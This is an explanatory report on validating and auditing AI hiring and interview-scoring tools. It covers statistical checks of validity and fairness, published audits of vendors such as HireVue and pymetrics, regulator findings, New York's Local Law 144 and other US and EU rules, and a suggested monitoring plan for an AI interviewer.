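An employer can have trained people rate a sample of answers, then compare their ratings with the software's scores. For HireVue's study, 30 raters practiced on sample answers, then rated one skill at a time, with at least two raters for each answer. Their average ratings had a reliability of 0.66, and the software's scores correlated with those averages at 0.66. This correlation is better than it looks because the human ratings contain error, so even perfectly accurate scores could correlate with them at only √0.66, or 0.81.

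An employer can compare the software's scores with those of human experts, though the experts may agree only moderately with each other. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), pairs of experts rated conversations for conflict resolution and project management. Even after several rounds of training, their agreement was between 0.45 and 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. An employer can't expect much closer agreement than that, but it doesn't prove the scores are valid, because the software may share the experts' biases, such as overrating fluent speakers.

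A fit score needs a separate check for this. The employer can have people rate each candidate's fluency, and give candidates a short extraversion questionnaire for research only. If the fit score correlates more strongly with those than with a careful measure of shared values, it is misnamed. To find out whether it predicts anything beyond fluency, the employer calculates a partial correlation:

(*r*FP − *r*FL × *r*LP) / √((1 − *r*FL²)(1 − *r*LP²)),

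where F is the fit score, L is fluency and P is performance. Suppose the fit score correlates at 0.15 with performance and 0.70 with fluency, and fluency correlates at 0.20 with performance. The partial correlation is 0.01. The fit score is then a worse measure of fluency under a more impressive name.

HireVue's study found signs of this problem even with carefully defined skills. The software's communication scores correlated more strongly with its scores for other skills (0.74) than with trained raters' judgments of communication. This may be partly because the developers first trained the underlying language model to predict communication ratings, then used its output in the scoring models for all the other skills. Good communicators also give clearer evidence of their other skills. The study suggests measuring communication with its own questions to separate it from the other skills.

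According to SIOP's *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022) Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, models trained on interviewers' ratings of personality measured the intended traits better than models trained on candidates' descriptions of themselves.

### Does a score mean the same thing for every group?

If men and women with the same score go on to perform differently, the score is unfair to one of them. Psychologists call this differential prediction and usually test for it with

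performance = *a* + *b* × score + *c* × group + *d* × (score × group).

The employer codes the group as 1 for women and 0 for men, and shifts the scores so that their average is zero. If *c* is positive, women with an average score outperform men with the same score, so a common cutoff turns away women who would have done well. If *d* is not zero, the score predicts performance more strongly for one sex. Comparing the correlations within each group can't reveal a constant penalty on women's scores, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the correlation.

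Such differences are hard to detect. If the correlation were 0.25 for one group and 0.05 for the other, a study would need about 375 hires from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding no significant difference in a small sample is therefore weak evidence of fairness.

Even a large study can give the wrong answer if supervisors share the recruiters' bias. Take the invented model from earlier that learned from recruiters' fit ratings. Its scores had a correlation of 0.22 with true performance and 0.89 with similarity to the recruiters. Suppose the supervisors come from the same background as the recruiters, and rate their staff by

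rating = 0.8 × true performance + 0.3 × similarity + noise,

with every quantity again on a scale with a variance of 1.

| | Score learned from recruiters | Score based on quality alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true performance | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Correlation with supervisors' ratings | 0.45 | 0.40 |

An employer relying on the validation study would choose the wrong score. Similarity raises both the interview score and the supervisor's rating, so the two agree partly because they contain the same error. The test for differential prediction would also understate the score's bias. In this example, the two groups perform equally well, but one is half a standard deviation less similar to the recruiters. The score underestimates that group's true performance by about 0.11 standard deviations relative to the other group. When performance is measured by supervisors' ratings, the underestimate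 appears to be only about 0.05.

Testing the score against a different outcome might fix this, but more data wouldn't. The billing company could count faults that reached customers, or ask someone to judge pieces of work without knowing who did them. Customer ratings help too, though customers have biases of their own. If a score predicts only supervisors' opinions, the company should suspect that it has found a shared preference.

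### When does a change call for a new validation?

Evidence that a score is valid applies to the system that produced the score. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports that software's agreement with human markers depends on the model, the prompt and the institution. In the audit of nine models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro ranked the ten sample answers quite differently, with a correlation of 0.25. With only ten answers, the true correlation could be far higher or lower, but an employer shouldn't assume that rankings will stay the same after an upgrade.

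| What changes | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Transcribe old recordings again and compare errors and scores across accents |
| Model or scoring prompt | Rescore old transcripts, then repeat the consistency, human agreement and group checks |
| Questions or rating scale | Repeat the content review and all the scoring checks, and collect new outcomes |
| Job or type of applicant | Start again from the job analysis |

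An employer can test a new model more easily than it could test a new human interviewer, because it can run the model on transcripts of people it hired earlier and compare the new scores with how those people performed, without waiting another year. It should set some of these transcripts aside while adjusting the prompt and use them only for the final test.

Checking that the new scores resemble the old ones isn't enough. If the old score had validity *v* and the two sets of scores correlate at *ρ*, the new validity can lie anywhere within

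*vρ* ± √((1 − *v*²)(1 − *ρ*²)).

If the old scores have a validity of 0.40 and correlate 0.90 with the new scores, the new scores' validity could be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.76. It would be 0.36 if the new scores differed from the old ones only by random noise, but the employer can't know whether they do without looking at outcomes.

New questions are the hardest change to test, because old transcripts contain no answers to them. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) notes that large training sets may be hard to obtain when an interview has new questions every year. The personality models in SIOP's brief did generalize to new questions, so a new question doesn't necessarily make a score invalid. But an employer that rewrites its whole interview every year will never collect enough outcomes to test any version. It would do better to keep most questions fixed, replace one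 at a time, and leave each new question out of the total score until it has been through the same checks.

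## What do audits of AI hiring tools check, and what do they miss?

Most audits of AI hiring tools check whether the software selects some groups at lower rates than others, but few check whether its scores predict how well people work. New York City has required yearly audits since 2023, but employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and researchers have found few published results.

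### Three kinds of audit

The most common audit compares the selection rates of different groups, usually with the impact ratio. Auditors need only the tool's decisions and each applicant's group, so they can audit any software this way. But a tool that doesn't predict performance can pass, like the coin toss described earlier, and a useful tool can fail. In this invented example, two tools each select 200 of 1,000 applicants to Carla's billing-software company.

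| Tool | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives random scores | 100 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Tests skill with billing software | 80 of 500 | 120 of 500 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The skills test fails the four-fifths rule, perhaps because fewer of the women in this pool had used billing software before. But it predicts performance about as well as a good structured interview, so the company might still be able to justify it under the disparate impact rules described earlier. Equal selection rates can also hide unfair treatment. If the women who applied were stronger than the men, a tool that marked women down could still select both at the same rate.

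In a second kind of audit, the auditor changes one feature of an application, keeps the rest the same and checks whether the score changes, as in the earlier experiments with names on résumés. This shows whether that feature affects the score, but it only covers features that someone thought to change. A tool that ignores names but rewards candidates for mentioning climbing would pass a test that changes only names.

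Auditors can also read design documents, question the developers and inspect the code. This can reveal a problem before anyone applies, such as a model trained on recruiters' general impressions. However, the documents describe what the developers meant the software to do, which may differ from what it does.

### The HireVue and pymetrics audits

In 2020 the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) examined one use of HireVue's software, its ready-made assessments for graduates and other early-career applicants. These scored applicants on eight qualities, including adaptability and team orientation, based on recorded answers and games. The highest-ranked candidates advanced to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard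 to fairness and bias issues".

ORCAA looked at whether the software predicted the scores that trained reviewers would have given, or that candidates would have earned on psychometric tests, but did not look at job performance. It also relied on HireVue's own account of whether the company had made the promised improvements.

The audit did prompt the useful discovery that HireVue's software sent videos to a person for scoring at different rates for different ethnic groups. It sent about 5% of all videos because they contained too little usable speech, and very short answers, such as "I don't know", were a main cause. HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers and then let the software score them, which closed the gap in how often videos went to a person. ORCAA's summary doesn't report how those candidates then scored, and someone who answers as briefly as Carla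 might have preferred the human reviewer.

HireVue's test for bias can miss large gaps. HireVue treats an impact ratio above 0.80 as reassuring if the sample has at least 400 people, with 50 or more in each group. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 30% for a group of 350 and 21% for a group of 50, which gives a ratio of 0.70. The observed ratio would still exceed 0.80 by chance about three times in ten.

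Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* calls the HireVue audit "highly limited" because ORCAA relied on documents and conversations and did not analyze the company's data or models itself. It also accuses HireVue of misrepresenting the audit in a press release. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reports that only about 20% of HireVue's customers used its predictive scoring at the time, while the rest had people review the videos.

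Brookings considers the audit of pymetrics much more thorough than HireVue's. Researchers from Northeastern University examined seven models, some picked at random from recent clients, and had access to documents, data and source code. They also ran artificial data through the code to look for failures, and kept the right to publish. They found that the modeling process complied with the legal standard on discrimination, but did not disclose bias statistics for the finished models. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) reported that HireVue's chief data scientist agreed the two audits were "very different".

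Even the better audit couldn't establish how pymetrics's models would treat later applicants, because a process can meet the standard on a developer's data and still fail it on the people who apply. The study of 4 million applications described earlier still found low impact ratios for Black applicants in some positions.

Both companies paid their auditors. The Northeastern researchers had other income and received their grant before delivering results, while a consultancy depends on clients who may not hire it again after a harsh report. Brookings therefore recommends that companies pay auditors before seeing the results and have no other financial ties to them.

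### When irrelevant changes alter the score

A résumé's format shouldn't affect a judgment of the applicant's personality. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that claim to infer personality from résumés or social media. Both gave substantially different results for the same person's résumé and LinkedIn profile. Crystal's scores also often differed between PDF and plain-text versions of the same résumé.

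People write different things on LinkedIn and in their resumes, which partly explains the LinkedIn result, although the vendors treat the two sources as interchangeable. The PDF result is harder to excuse. Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product could be considered a valid test.

One textbook standard is that a test used for decisions about individuals should have a reliability of at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, about one in five candidates who score in the top half would land in the bottom half if scored again at a reliability of 0.80, and about one in ten would at 0.95.

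Outsiders can run this kind of audit without a vendor's cooperation, but vendors also run similar tests on their own tools. Eightfold's *Rethinking interviews* claims that the company's AI interviewer treats candidates fairly by race and gender. Eightfold interviewed 275 artificial candidates, then repeated the interviews once with each candidate's gender changed and once with race changed. The average score was 3.90 in the original interviews, 3.92 with gender changed, and 3.93 with race changed.

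Averages like these can't rule out bias. If half the changes switched a candidate from male to female and the other half did the reverse, a constant advantage for men would lower half the scores, raise the other half and leave the average unchanged. Eightfold's score results don't separate the two directions. The company also reports nothing about accent or disability, or about whether the scores predict anything at work.

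### What the UK regulator found

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ran voluntary audits of companies that make AI recruitment tools. Its report, *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), covers software that scores interview transcripts but excludes generative AI, so some of its findings may not apply to interviewers built on language models.

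Many of the companies tested for bias with the four-fifths rule. The auditors found problems that an impact ratio wouldn't reveal. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with protected characteristics. One company had not formally tested its tool's accuracy before launch and relied on the tool being "at least better than random". The ICO accepted that this tool gave only indicative grades to support managers, but warned that that standard would usually be too low for software that makes decisions alone.

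Several companies guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity, often from their names, and used the guesses to test for bias. Wrong guesses can make a biased tool look fair. Suppose two groups of equal size have selection rates of 30% and 21%, and the guesses are wrong for 20% of each group. The measured rates would be 28.2% and 22.8%, so a true impact ratio of 0.70 would appear as 0.81. The ICO recommends asking candidates directly, for example in an optional survey after the recruitment process.

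The ICO (2024) made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. The regulator said it had confirmed that the companies acted on them.

In March 2026, the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably letting software make decisions without meaningful human involvement. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, efficiency and human judgment conflicted most noticeably in rejections. One company in the report receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 jobs. Spending five minutes on each of the 9,900 rejections would take a person about 825 hours.

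Since February 5, 2026, UK law has allowed employers to automate hiring decisions if they provide safeguards, including a right to challenge the result, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. But an employer that wrongly believes a person is making the decisions may not provide those safeguards. The ICO found that many employers already had procedures for contesting hiring decisions, which they could adapt.

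### Speech recognition errors

Engineers measure the quality of an interview transcript by the word error rate, which is

(wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken.

In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from five large technology companies on recorded interviews with Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved since then, so an employer should use these figures as a reason to measure the gap in its own system, not as an estimate of that gap. Brookings also warns of potential problems with dialects and regional speech. When ORCAA wrote its report, HireVue had compared native and non-native English speakers, but the report doesn't give the results. HireVue had not yet looked at regional accents.

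There is less evidence on disability. People consulted for the HireVue audit worried that recording a video might disadvantage candidates with speech disorders. Employers often don't collect data on disability, so auditors can't calculate an impact ratio. Even if they could, an average across all disabled candidates would reveal little about how the tool treats someone who stutters. Auditors could learn more by paying people with different speech disabilities to take the interview, then comparing the machine's transcripts and scores with those of careful human listeners.

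A transcript with a low error rate can still change the meaning of an answer, because some words matter more than others. If Carla says "I didn't wait until the launch" and the transcript reads "I did wait until the launch", one wrong word makes her prompt warning look late.

Software may also give a plausible score to an answer it can't process properly. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview entirely in German and received 6 out of 9 for English competency. A comparison of selection rates could miss a fault like this, because the fault might affect every group equally.

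### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Violations cost up to $1,500 a day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

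The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of them. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The law sets no passing mark and requires no evidence of validity. It also leaves out age and disability, so Carla couldn't learn from an audit how a tool treats people over 50.

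Using the median can hide a gap that appears at the employer's real cutoff. Suppose two equally large groups have average scores a quarter of a standard deviation apart. About 55% of the higher-scoring group and 45% of the other would score above the median, for a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, it would interview about 12.2% of the higher-scoring group and 7.8% of the other, for a ratio of 0.64.

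The law gives auditors a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules don't specify how auditors should get access to the software, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. Employers can also exclude some historical data if they disclose the choice. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software for these audits, and in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) they identified problems with the required metrics, the groups covered and the reliability of the data.

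Employers have even more freedom to decide whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. It would apply to a New York company that gives an AI score 40% of the weight in a decision and two other factors 30% each, but not if the company used the same software and weighted all three equally.

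For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and candidate notices from 13. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with missing documents uses no covered tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring its duties, so the missing documents don't prove that it broke the law. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

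In the published results, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.80, but an employer with a bad result might risk a fine rather than publish evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. People in the industry also said that many, if not most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. The published reports omitted about 20% of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of these were for Indigenous groups.

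Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

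Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, although the comptroller found that the law allows this.

The department has since become more aggressive under a new commissioner, with more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) reports that the department has issued its first fines under Local Law 144 since January, but names no employer that has paid one.

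### Duties in California, Illinois, Colorado and the EU

California and Illinois now explicitly apply their discrimination laws to AI in hiring, and Colorado has replaced a broad AI law with a narrower one.

California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring, which took effect in October 2025, require employers to keep data from these systems for four years. If an applicant sues, the quality and results of the employer's bias tests can count as evidence, as can the employer's response to those results. Under the regulations, software that analyzes tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate against people with disabilities, so an employer may have to offer another format. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) described an "increasingly complex compliance landscape" for employers there.

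California's privacy regulations add duties from January 1, 2027, mainly for larger businesses whose software replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. These businesses will have to notify candidates in advance, explain the software's decision on request and let candidates opt out. One exception to the opt-out applies if candidates can appeal to a person with the authority to change the decision. Another covers hiring software that solely assesses a person's ability to do the job, works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A behavior score with good evidence could qualify for this exception more easily than a general fit rating.

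Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups. Employers must also disclose their use of AI to applicants. Under an older Illinois law, employers that use AI to analyze recorded video interviews must explain beforehand how the AI works, get the applicant's consent, and delete the video within 30 days if the applicant asks.

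Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law before it took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, will apply from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, and Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* confirms that these include decisions about job applicants.

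The new law drops the general duty of care and the yearly impact assessments but sets penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Employers must notify people about the tool and explain adverse outcomes within 30 days, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). Rejected applicants can correct inaccurate personal data and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so Carla couldn't use it to sue.

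The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment and selection systems as high-risk. Providers will have to manage risks, check their data, document the system and make human oversight possible, while employers will have to keep logs and inform candidates. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027. The Act's ban on inferring emotions from people's faces or voices at work has applied since February 2025, and the European Commission interprets it as covering recruitment.

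### A monitoring plan for an AI interviewer

None of these laws fully specifies which test results should make an employer switch off an AI interviewer, so employers have to set their own limits. They should write these limits down before launch, because a bad result will be easier to excuse once recruiters depend on the software.

For each interview, the employer should log the versions of the model, prompt, questions and rating scale. It should keep the transcript, the follow-up questions, each score with the words that support it, and the final decision and the name of the person responsible for it. The log should also include technical failures, unfinished interviews and requests for another format. Data on race, sex, age and disability should come from a voluntary survey and stay in a separate file that recruiters and the scoring model can't see.

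The limits in this schedule are suggestions, not legal standards:

| When | What to test | What stops AI scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch and after every change | Rescore a fixed set of answers with altered names, wording and facts | Irrelevant changes alter more pass decisions than rescoring the same text does |
| Before launch and every quarter | Compare machine and human transcripts across accents and speech disabilities | Transcription errors change pass decisions more often for one group |
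| Every month | Compare selection and completion rates by group | For two months, an impact ratio is below 0.80, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the employer has no evidence that the score is job-related |
| Every month | Have people score a sample of rejected candidates without seeing the AI's scores | They find an error that is likely to recur |
| Every year | Compare scores with later performance and commission an outside audit | There are enough hires to detect the expected validity, but no sign of it |

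The employer should investigate after one bad month of selection rates but stop the scoring only after a second, because frequent testing produces false alarms. A fair tool with a 5% chance of failing each monthly test has a 46% chance of failing at least one in a year. A small company may have to combine several months of data.

The sample of rejected candidates matters because recruiters will otherwise meet only the people the software passed. If 3% of rejections are mistaken, a random sample of 100 rejections has about a 95% chance of including at least one mistaken one. When the employer stops AI scoring, human reviewers can score the recordings on the same scale so that hiring can continue. They should also recheck recent rejections that the fault could have affected.

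Candidates need enough information to contest a score. The rejection message should name the behaviors the interview assessed and link to the transcript, the scores and the words used to justify them. It should also give a deadline and a contact who can arrange another format. Someone who hasn't seen the AI's score should then listen to the recording and rate the answer again, with the authority to reverse the decision while the job is still open.

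If Carla found "I did wait" in her transcript, she could point out the error without having to prove discrimination. The reviewer would correct her score and check other candidates' transcripts for the same mistake. The company shouldn't treat a low number of appeals as proof that its scores are accurate. It should submit a few test appeals each year to check that they reach a person who can act on them.
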